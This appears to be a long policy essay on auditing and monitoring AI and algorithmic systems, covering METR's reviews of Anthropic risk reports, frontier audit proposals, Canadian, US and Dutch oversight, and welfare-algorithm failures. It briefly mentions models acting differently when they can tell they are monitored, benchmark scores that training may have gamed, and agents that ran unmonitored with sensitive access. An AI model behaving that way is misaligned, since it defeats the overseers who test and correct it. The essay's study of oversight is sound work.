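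| Section reviewed | Anthropic's position | What METR used | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, February 2026 report | Catastrophic risk was very low | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support this |
| Misalignment, August 2026 report | Risk was low | The internal report alone | Probably true, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| Automated R&D, August 2026 report | Catastrophic risk was low | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

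The first row comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and the last from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

The last row shows what an external reviewer can add. METR and Anthropic agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But an early warning threshold is supposed to trigger before the risk becomes high, so whether the models had crossed it is a separate and important question. An internal reviewer might have raised the same doubt, but the public would probably not have heard about it.

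Even with near-employee access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it meant. More access can remove a suspicion that the company is hiding something, but it can't resolve this uncertainty when the scientific method needed to interpret the evidence doesn't exist yet.

### A proposal to audit whole companies

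In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to turn such reviews into a profession. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user or paying customer. Participation was voluntary, contracts were confidential, and most assessments were one-off tests of a model.

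They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples.
- Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
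- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels measure how strong the check is, whereas Canada's measure how risky the system is. Under the proposal, a reader could see whether a reassuring result came from a week of reading or from months inside the company. Canadian peer reviews would benefit from a similar label, because "an expert reviewed this system" could mean that someone tested it on a thousand old files or read the documentation over a weekend.

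Brundage and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine the whole company. An accurate test of the flagship product can still mislead people about the developer. The company may have an internal research model with broader permissions, or may change a filter after the test. It may connect components that are safe separately but dangerous together, or protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. In its June progress report, METR (2026) similarly found periodic, company-wide assessment more promising than assessing each model separately at release.

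This suits a company that constantly changes its models, and it clearly improves on the Canadian approach of assessing one system at a time. The benefits office would still not learn from it whether its assistant works, because an audit of the provider would not cover what the software firm built around the model.

The office could use Brundage and colleagues' recommendation to write audit requirements into public procurement, especially in high-stakes areas such as health and defence. A national government that buys for hundreds of offices has far more leverage than one small office, and might refuse to buy any model without a current audit.

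Auditors' independence will be hard to secure. The proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Three of the paper's contributors work at METR, which already does this kind of review, so they have a stake in the proposal. Their criticisms of current practice may still be right, and METR's own experience illustrates most of the weaknesses they describe.

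Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditors, because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. If a company reports good scores on an alignment benchmark, its training may simply have taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

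A financial auditor can check whether the cash recorded in the accounts matches the cash in the bank. METR had to judge whether eight claims together showed that the risk was low, and several of those claims were about things that "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" describe only loosely. Her objection applies most strongly to audits that end in a simple certificate, and less to published reviews that explain their reasoning, because those reviews can show people where the science is missing. Her objection is also a reason to require companies to publish more evidence, so that more than one reviewer can interpret it.

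### A fixed set of questions, without a total

The Canadian form offers a remedy for part of Cotra's complaint. Every department answers the same questions in the same order, so an outsider can compare their answers on, for example, whether their decisions are reversible. Frontier companies mostly use their own outlines for their reports. A regulator could require every provider to answer a common set of questions about each major version, such as which internal uses the provider monitors, what share of that activity the monitoring covers, and which serious problems the provider has found since the last report. Readers would still have to judge the answers, but they could spot an evasive one more easily by comparing it with a competitor's.

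The AIA's score should not be reused for frontier models. A frontier provider filling in the AIA for its model alone wouldn't know what decisions its customers will make with the model, what data they will use or whom the decisions will affect. Those three areas account for 115 of the 169 points. The provider would follow the instruction to choose the lowest option for each unknown answer. Assuming that option is worth zero, the provider could score at most 54 points, or 32%, so even a highly capable model could not be rated above Level II.

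Scoring each model by its worst plausible use would put every frontier model at or near the top level, since all of them can summarise a disability file or help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The score would then no longer distinguish one model from another. Averaging over uses would also fail, because in the benefits office thousands of harmless emails would outweigh the few hundred requests that determine whether someone can pay the rent.

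Splitting the form would work better. The provider would answer the questions about the model once for all its customers and update its answers with each significant version. The software firm would add what it had changed. The office would answer the questions about its own decisions, claimants and data, and could still receive a score, because it would be assessing a particular use. If the provider refused to give an answer the office needed, the form would record the refusal instead of the lowest score.

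Outside review should be split the same way. A few well-resourced auditors could examine each provider, since only they would have the access and expertise to test claims about hidden capabilities or internal monitoring. A local reviewer who knows disability law could take over the supervisor's quarterly check of the office's requests. Both should publish their findings in full where they can and list what they had to leave out, as METR did.

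### Can a weak assessment still help?

People who work with impact assessments often reply that critics pay too much attention to the document, when the real benefit comes from the process of writing it. A developer has to talk to a lawyer, a manager has to explain why the agency needs the software, and somebody asks what happens to people who can't use a computer. They consider the assessment a success if the team then drops a bad idea or adds an appeal route, even if the final form is dull and half empty.

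The Canadian procedure begins when design starts, while changes are still easy to make, and departments have to consult their lawyers even earlier, at the concept stage. Its mitigation questions also give a project team a checklist of things it may not have considered, regardless of how the answers affect the project's score. The IAMA relies almost entirely on the value of the discussion it prompts.

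Having to write risk reports may have pushed Anthropic to fix problems. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes several embarrassing disclosures in one of them, including an instance in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Staff who have to list such failures every few months have a reason to keep track of them and fix them before the next report. But the company also had other reasons to act, including a run of misalignment incidents and growing public pressure, so outsiders can't tell how much the reports contributed.

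The process can also change behaviour for the worse. A team that knows the 62-point threshold may spend its last month before launch collecting easy mitigation points instead of fixing a serious fault. An official who has signed a reassuring assessment may find it harder to admit later that the system is failing.

The reply's main weakness is that an agency can use it to defend almost any document. If Veterans Affairs leaves 94 answers about potential impacts blank, it can say that its staff had good discussions in private. That may be true, but neither a patient nor the next official who takes over the system has any way to know.

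With little extra work, Canada could test whether its Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) changes the systems being assessed. Departments already complete the AIA twice, at the start of design and just before launch, but they only have to publish the final results. If they published both versions and briefly explained each changed answer, readers could see whether the assessment had led a team to add a safeguard, narrow the system's purpose or keep a human in charge of refusals. Frontier providers could do the same with the drafts they give their reviewers, leaving out security details and trade secrets.

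## Monitoring after launch: what was required and what was done

Canadian departments complete both rounds of the AIA before launch, so neither can show how a system treats real claimants. Canada, the United States and the Netherlands all expect public bodies to keep checking a system once it is running, but leave most of the details to those bodies.

### Who has to check what, and how often

| Rules | Who checks | What they check | How often | Who sees the result |
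|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department | Unfair outcomes, compliance with the law, effectiveness | "On a scheduled basis" | The public, through updated AIAs and effectiveness data |
| US memorandum | The agency | Adverse effects of high-impact AI | Continuously | The agency; the public gets a short answer in the yearly inventory |
| Dutch recommendations | The public authority | Bias, and whether suppliers keep their agreements | Continuously | The authority, and the Court of Audit if it investigates |
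| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier, with help from the deployer | Performance and compliance | Throughout the system's life | Regulators |

Canada's monitoring duties are the most detailed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a presentation on proposed amendments, lists three: departments must monitor a system's outcomes, review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, and publish information on how well the system meets its programme's objectives. The wording doesn't specify an interval or a measure, so a department could look at its approval rates once every three years and say that it had a schedule.

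The presentation also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every time staff overrode the system, and use those records to fix problems. Overrides are a particularly good measure because they take almost no effort to collect. If caseworkers overrule an assistant in 8% of files one year and 1% the next, either the assistant has improved or the caseworkers have stopped reading the files. A supervisor would have to check some of the files to find out which.

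The Secretariat aimed to "increase and verify departmental compliance". Under the proposals, it would publish a yearly summary of departments' compliance reports. Departments would send it these reports before launch, so they couldn't contain anything learned from monitoring.

American agencies must monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects, and each impact assessment must include a plan for reassessing the system. Agencies normally keep the monitoring results internal.

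The Dutch have relied on recommendations. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) urged the cabinet to put agreements about algorithms in writing and to monitor compliance continuously. At the time, almost no ministry had a complete list of the algorithms it used.

The AI Act will turn some of this into law. Under the version adopted in 2024, the supplier of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The deployer must monitor the system and warn the supplier about risks. The postponement to December 2027 also covers these duties for software used to assess eligibility for benefits.

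### What American agencies reported

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses agencies had deployed as of the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about managing risk. A single missing answer put a system in that group, so the figure includes both nearly complete and almost empty entries.

Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for only about 41 of these systems (18.1%), most of them at Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The Department of Justice described training as in progress for all of its systems, and Veterans Affairs left the question blank for all of its own. Even the agencies with established training did not explain what operators learned about interpreting or overruling the output. Training matters for monitoring because the operator is usually the first person able to notice a mistake.

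Das and colleagues linked 1,332 pairs of entries from the 2024 and 2025 inventories, but only 26 of the pairs were for systems that had to answer the question about ongoing monitoring in both years. Agencies answered in both years for 16 of these systems, only in 2025 for one, and only in 2024 for nine. The sample is too small to show a trend, and the question changed between the two years.

Some of the fuller answers also left out how the agency would find errors. In its entry for the Passenger Security Assessment Model, Homeland Security acknowledged that the model could miss people, flag the wrong ones and be biased against certain types of traveller, but did not explain how anyone would notice a miss. Misses are hard to notice with any system that flags people. Officers who question a flagged traveller soon learn whether the flag was justified, but they learn nothing about the travellers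 the model did not flag. The agency can measure misses only by checking a random sample of those travellers.

Another Homeland Security tool, Hurricane Score, helped staff decide how strict the requirements on a person should be. In 2024 the department named false positives and bias as risks and said it dealt with both through error analysis and performance monitoring. Its 2025 entry mentioned only false positives. The department gave no reason for the change and retired the tool in July 2026.

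OMB had also dropped a useful question from 2024, which asked whether documentation of a system, such as its performance metrics and intended use, was available for review. Agencies reported complete documentation for 17.2% of entries, limited documentation for 31.9% and none for 16.3%. Without a record of how well a system worked at launch, staff will struggle to tell whether it has got worse.

The 2025 answers come from the inventory file that OMB published in April 2026. Veterans Affairs later supplied the missing answers for most of its systems and moved the rest into categories that did not require answers. Somebody has to test the systems while they are running to find out what agencies actually do, because a form can't show that.

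### Nine Dutch algorithms under audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2022. It chose nine algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. It also wanted a mix of simple and complex technology from different policy areas. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) summarises the results in English. The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), was published under the court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer.

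The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the court had written its own the year before. They covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles such as fairness and explainability included in all four areas. For each algorithm, the auditors answered a set of questions and scored the risk that remained after the organisation's safeguards. They failed any algorithm with a high remaining risk on even one important point, and three passed.

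| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helped decide who was medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Fine collection agency | Matched traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sent municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments | Passed | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scored requests for Covid support and approved low-risk ones | Failed | IT controls |
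| Benefits department | Assessed claims for rent allowance | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed claims for state pensions | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | Failed | No bias check, no privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searched for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | No clear agreement with the supplier |
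| National Office for Identity Data | Judged the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Could not check the supplier's software |

IT controls cover who can change the algorithm. Six of the nine organisations did not know which members of staff had access to the algorithm and its data. At the benefits department, the auditors tested the part of the rules that handles rent allowance. The full set of rules calculates €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A faulty change that affected one in a thousand of those households would reach 5,700 of them.

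The auditors found that most organisations had a clear purpose for their algorithm, but fewer measured regularly whether it still served that purpose or reassessed its risks. Many assumed that the system was working if no error messages appeared. But software can refuse a valid claim without producing an error message, because the refusal isn't a technical fault.

Most organisations also did not check for bias, and they did not routinely have staff who knew how. The Enterprise Agency used its experience with earlier applications to improve new versions of its model, but did not analyse the differences between what businesses requested and what it granted. It therefore could not show that its approvals and refusals were correct.

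The passport photograph software is the closest case to an office using a frontier model. The identity office had outsourced both development and maintenance, and its contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office could not check whether the software still worked properly. It had no way of its own to find out, for example, whether the software was worse at judging photographs of people with dark skin. The fine collection agency also depended on an outside party, the vehicle authority, for its address data, but it had a written agreement on the quality of the service and regularly checked performance and disruptions.

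All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and the only two complex ones, the police forecast and the photograph checker, failed. Nine systems are too few to prove a pattern, and the auditors, who had deliberately picked risky ones, warned against drawing conclusions about the whole government.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work on the shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called their response "particularly worrying" in its press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Two years later, *Focus on AI in central government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024) presented a wider survey of AI in 70 organisations. It reported that the government did not know whether many of its AI systems worked as intended. For more than half of the systems,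 the organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Court of Audit mostly examined how organisations controlled their algorithms. Amsterdam went further and measured how one algorithm affected different groups of people, first on old cases and then on live ones. The best account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

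Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers sent suspicious-looking welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could pick out fewer applications and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

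The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They used a type of algorithm whose scores staff could explain. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

Amsterdam also had to decide what "fair" meant. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions, some of which conflict. The city chose to compare how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups. If the model flagged 5% of blameless Dutch applicants and 10% of blameless foreign ones, it would fail, even if its overall accuracy was good.

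In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though nationality was not an input. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team ran the same test on the city's caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

The developers then reweighted the training examples so that cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a significant error counted for less, and similar cases involving Western applicants counted for more. The reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

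The city piloted the model on live applications from April to July 2023. The model scored nearly 1,600 of them, and a human also reviewed each one. The team had decided in advance to test whether the model treated applicants without bias and whether it found problem applications better than caseworkers did. It failed both tests. The model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

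The investigation doesn't establish why the bias reversed. It may have reversed because the training data came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose a group makes up 5% of 1,600 applicants and the model wrongly flags 10% of applicants in every group. On average, it would wrongly flag eight people in that group, but chance alone could easily produce any number from three to 13. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias against half the population, but often not one against a small minority.

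Some members of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023 because he would have found it hard to defend. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

A council of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city to drop the idea in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The pilot gave them good reason to feel vindicated. But Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the city then went back to relying on caseworkers, who have biases of their own. Amsterdam promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times. Ending the pilot was reasonable, since the model was no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to help, but it did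 nothing for the applicants they wrongly flag.

The monitoring worked much better than the model. It compared the software with the existing process, used live cases and led an official to make a decision. But Smart Check's entry in the national register, *Researchworthiness* (Algorithm Register), is misleading. The entry, last edited in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted both claims, and the entry includes none of the pilot's results.

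### What practitioners told NIST

The Dutch tests were possible because each system had a single task and the auditors or city staff could access the data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes newer AI, especially frontier models, harder to monitor. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US government's standards institute.

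The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium. Staff took notes but did not record the sessions. They also collected 87 papers published by June 2025. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers by type of monitoring and type of problem. This method is good for finding out what worries practitioners, but it can't show how common each problem is. The material is also now about 18 months old.

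The researchers arrived at six categories of monitoring. In the benefits office from earlier sections, they might look like this:

| Category | Question | Something to measure | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Summaries that omit a key medical fact | The office |
| Operational | Is the service reliable? | Outages on deadline days | The software firm and the provider |
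| Human factors | Can people understand it and work well with it? | How often caseworkers correct a summary | The office and the software firm |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to extract other claimants' data | The software firm and the provider |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Refusal letters that lack a proper reason | The office |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people broadly? | Refusals of disabled claimants across many offices | A ministry or statistical office |

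Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, and security less. This suggests that researchers have studied attacks on AI systems more than everyday errors, such as a tired caseworker making a wrong decision by relying on a plausible summary.

Participants also said that monitoring costs money, qualified staff are scarce, and companies have little reason to publish bad news. Even the basic terms were unsettled, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another said it was unclear what anyone should do when monitoring turned up an anomaly.

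A more technical obstacle is the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable answers to compare a system's output with. In a benefits office, a successful appeal shows that a refusal was wrong, but it may come a year later, and many people never appeal. The office could have experienced caseworkers decide a sample of files without the assistant, but that would take them away from waiting claims.

Researchers also worry that a model might behave differently when it can tell that someone is monitoring it. Results from recognizable test questions would then be falsely reassuring. The office could reduce this risk by mixing its test files with ordinary work.

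### The provider has the logs and the office sees the effects

Each company in the supply chain sees only part of what happens. Rao and colleagues quote research by Bommasani and co-authors, who point out that developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. A deployer such as the benefits office can see that refusals went up in March, but not that the provider changed the model that month or that other customers had the same trouble.

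The AI Act only partly solves this. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. If the software firm or the provider stores the logs, the office will need a contractual right to them. The law can also limit sharing, since logs may contain personal data that a company can't pass on without consent, and companies have often promised their business customers confidentiality.

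The office's logs don't capture all AI use. Workshop participants said that employees sometimes ask AI services work questions through personal accounts or devices, even when their employer provides an approved tool. If caseworkers find the approved assistant slow and paste files into another one at home, the official error rate could fall while more mistakes reach claimants.

### Privacy limits what a monitor can read

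The most useful evidence of harm is often the most private. For example, somebody has to read a doctor's letter to see whether the assistant misread it. Removing names doesn't always protect people, because the time and details of a request can still identify them. Grouping similar conversations, as Anthropic did for outside researchers, protects users better but hides rare problems.

Bias checks are also difficult because they can require personal data that the model itself does not use. Amsterdam kept nationality out of its model but needed to know applicants' nationalities to discover that the model was treating them differently. The Dutch police collected nationality data that their forecasting system did not use, and the auditors criticised them for gathering more than they needed. Checking for bias would have been one legitimate reason to hold such data, but the police had no such check.

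A public office can measure an assistant's error rates by group better than an AI company can. It already holds the claimants' files lawfully, and a small team with restricted access could use sensitive details for testing while keeping them out of the assistant. The team could then publish the error rates without publishing anyone's file. An AI company that collected the same details about its customers' clients to run these tests would create a new privacy risk.

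### Models change faster than the reports about them

Yearly reporting was slow even for ordinary government software. By July 2026, about three months after OMB published the merged inventory, Homeland Security had retired Hurricane Score and three other listed uses.

A frontier model makes the delay worse because the product can change while its name and purpose stay the same. Suppose a provider releases a new version every three months, and an agency describes its assistant in January. The description appears in April and remains the official record until the following April. By then the provider has released five newer versions, and any test results in the entry apply to a model that staff no longer use.

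More frequent reviews help only up to a point. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument was quick for work of this kind, but it covered the company's models only as of July. A workshop participant in Rao and colleagues' report described organisations having the same trouble keeping up, because they have to check that a vendor's new features comply with policy before switching them on.

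### Monitoring duties that would work for a frontier model

Canada requires a department to update its AIA when a system's functions or scope change. This is better than a yearly deadline because it ties the work to changes in risk. For frontier models, the rule needs a clearer trigger. The provider knows when it has changed the model, so it should have to tell customers before each significant new version, change to the safety filters or new ability to act, such as browsing the web or sending messages. The software firm should do the same for its own changes.

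The office could then rerun a fixed set of tests, such as summarising 300 old files for which experienced staff have agreed on the correct summary. If the old version made serious mistakes in 5% of them and the new one does so in 10%, the errors will rise from about 15 to 30, and the office will probably notice. A rise from 5% to 6% means only three more errors, which could be chance. But if 40 offices each test 300 different files and pool their results, the same rise means about 120 more errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. A ministry could organise this so that small offices don't have to find their own experts.

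Monitoring rules should also specify what to measure, which few of the government rules do. Amsterdam's officials could act on their pilot because they had decided beforehand what success meant. For the benefits office, a good rule would specify the error to look for, the groups to compare, the caseworkers' own error rate as a baseline, and the level at which a named manager must step in. The measures need to change occasionally, because staff who know that the ministry counts overrides may stop recording them. Providers can't choose all these measures for their customers, but they can report what only they see, such as how often a new version fails at tasks that the old one handled well.

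Outsiders also need a right to test. Amsterdam checked its model for bias by gender and nationality, and reported that the model had failed. The journalists had the model itself, so they could also check for bias against applicants with children, which the city had not done. They found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents too. A frontier provider is unlikely to give journalists its weights, but it could keep each version available for a year after replacing it and let approved researchers, auditors and public agencies run their own files on it. That would also help a claimant whose appeal comes up months after the provider has moved everyone to a newer model.

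## How harm came to light: complaints, courts, reporters and incident reports

Amsterdam found the faults in Smart Check because it tested the model on live cases before relying on it. In most of the well-known failures of government algorithms, nobody ran such a test, and the people who lost money were the first to notice. The public learned of the harm anywhere from a few days to more than ten years after a system was first used.

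### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% if their income is low. The tax authority pays in advance and settles the final amount later. In 2013 it began using a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reconstructed how the model worked from a report by the Dutch data protection authority and from parliamentary documents.

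The model was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and non-citizens got higher scores. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official and suspended those parents' payments. The official had no information about why the score was high.

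Strict repayment rules then meant that a check could ruin a family. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature on a childcare contract. If a parent it had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some broke up. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The harm fell disproportionately on people with low incomes or a migration background.

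Four public advisory bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The public learned of the scandal in 2018. The data protection authority reported on the use of nationality in July 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The cabinet then admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

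The early warnings were about debt. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and neither journalists nor politicians could find out how the model worked. Seven years passed before a regulator published how the model used nationality.

The tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. Officials completing an IAMA would have been asked which data the model used and which rights it could affect, so "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" would have been hard to miss. They might still have defended using it, since the government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but they would have had to do so before any parent lost money.

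An assessment of the model would have done less to address the repayment rules or what officials did by hand. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A database search like this would probably not appear in any inventory of algorithms.

### Student grants and a list of email addresses

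DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk score to help decide whose homes inspectors should visit. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), the score used type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher.

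None of these criteria mentions ethnicity, and each has a plausible connection to fraud. A reviewer reading an impact assessment could easily have approved them. In practice, the criteria selected a disproportionate number of students with a migration background, and later steps made the disparity worse.

Several people told DUO that something was wrong. DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) describes one of them, a student with a Turkish background. Inspectors visited his aunt in 2014 and, he said, told her that "we see a lot of that with your kind". He wrote to DUO and got no reply, then filed an official complaint in 2021. DUO apologised only in 2023, after the broadcaster NOS asked about the case.

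Another student received an email accusing him of fraud and could see that DUO had sent it to 29 others, most of whom seemed to have a minority background. His lawyer asked for the risk profile but never received it. The judge considered the request legitimate and ruled that the student did not have to repay €10,000. That ended the case, so the court never examined the profile.

Reporters from NOS and the investigative group Investico finally tallied the cases by speaking to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students over ten years. In their 376 cases, 97% of the students had ethnic minority roots (DutchNews.nl, 2023). Each lawyer had averaged about a dozen cases, enough to arouse suspicion but not to prove much, while DUO had been involved in all of them. DUO lost a quarter of the court cases, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, but never evaluated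 how well its algorithm worked.

The 97% figure describes students who hired a lawyer, so it doesn't measure how biased the score itself was. The education minister commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate, and PwC concluded that the system had discriminated indirectly (DutchNews.nl, 2024). PwC had no data on the students' own backgrounds, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood, according to the minister's answers to parliament in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen. Statistics Netherlands later supplied better data, which showed a slightly larger disparity, according to the university newspaper Ad Valvas.

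An agency in DUO's position may therefore need the national statistics office's help to compare outcomes between groups. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, argued that public bodies could keep using such algorithms if officials understood them well enough and guarded against tunnel vision. In May 2026, however, NL Times (2026) reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

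The minister suspended the fraud system in 2023, and DUO now chooses homes to visit at random. The government has repaid the fines and the grants it had reclaimed. It is also offering €2,000 to each of about 10,000 students who had to pay, and €500 to each of 12,000 others whom inspectors visited but who faced no financial consequences. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because DUO's evidence against them counts as unlawful.

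### Rotterdam, California and Canada

From 2017, Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a model that used 315 inputs, including age, sex and command of Dutch. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that the results could be biased, and Rotterdam stopped using the model that year. In 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of the model and its training data. They needed access to the model to show who was most at risk. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

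At the end of 2020, California's employment department ran existing unemployment claims through fraud-detection software and stopped payments on about 1.1 million of them. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 of those claims had been legitimate. The legitimate claimants noticed the problem within days, without an investigation, because their payments had stopped.

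A short trial could have prevented most of this harm. If staff had checked a random sample of 200 flagged claims before stopping any payments, they would have found that roughly 110 were genuine. California's first inventory omitted the software, and even a complete inventory is no substitute for such a trial.

Canadian lawyers worry that Chinook, the immigration tool missing from the federal AI Register, encourages officers to refuse applications too quickly, but the dispute has not produced comparable evidence. To show that it does, they would need to compare refusals made with and without the tool, and applicants often can't tell whether an officer used it.

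| System | Who brought the harm to light | Time from first use | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, lawyers, journalists and the Ombudsman; later a regulator and parliament | 5 years until the public knew; 7 until the regulator's report on nationality | Cabinet resigned; at least €30,000 for each wrongly accused parent |
| DUO student grants | Reporters who collected lawyers' cases | 11 years | Random home visits; repayment and compensation |
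| Rotterdam welfare checks | City audit office, then journalists | About 4 years | City stopped using the model |
| California unemployment claims | Claimants whose payments stopped | Days | Department resumed payments on claims it found to be legitimate |

The Californian software affected hundreds of thousands of people in the same week. DUO's inspectors visited about 22,000 students over eleven years, and each student had reason to think the visit was an isolated mistake. How quickly the harm was discovered probably depended more on how suddenly it occurred than on its total size.

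The table also includes only failures that became public. Agencies rarely announce that they dropped a bad model before launch, and the public knows the details of Amsterdam's pilot mainly because the city opened its files to journalists. The table therefore can't show how many harms internal checks prevented, or whether outsiders are generally better than agencies at finding mistakes.

### Appeals as a source of evidence

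An appeal is meant to correct one decision, but many appeals together can show that a system keeps making the same mistake. For that to happen, people must know that software played a part in the decision and have somewhere to object, and somebody must count and compare the objections.

In the childcare scandal, parents' challenges failed at the outset because the tax authority wouldn't explain its decisions. Students could take DUO to court, and some won, but neither DUO nor the courts looked at the cases together. DUO said it had never received an official complaint about discriminatory checks, although a student had filed one two years earlier. An agency can easily miss important complaints if it counts only those filed under the correct category.

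Appeals also miss most errors. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 400 people in a year. Half of them learn that an assistant summarised their file, and one in five of those objects, which makes 40 objections. If the office upholds 30, it records only 30 of the 400 errors. If it then improves its letters so that everyone learns about the assistant, upheld objections double to 60, although the assistant is no worse. A manager who looked only at the total would think the new letters had caused a problem.

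The people who object are also not typical, because they tend to have more time, better language skills or a lawyer. An office should therefore use appeals to learn what kinds of mistakes occur, and check a random sample of files to estimate how often they occur.

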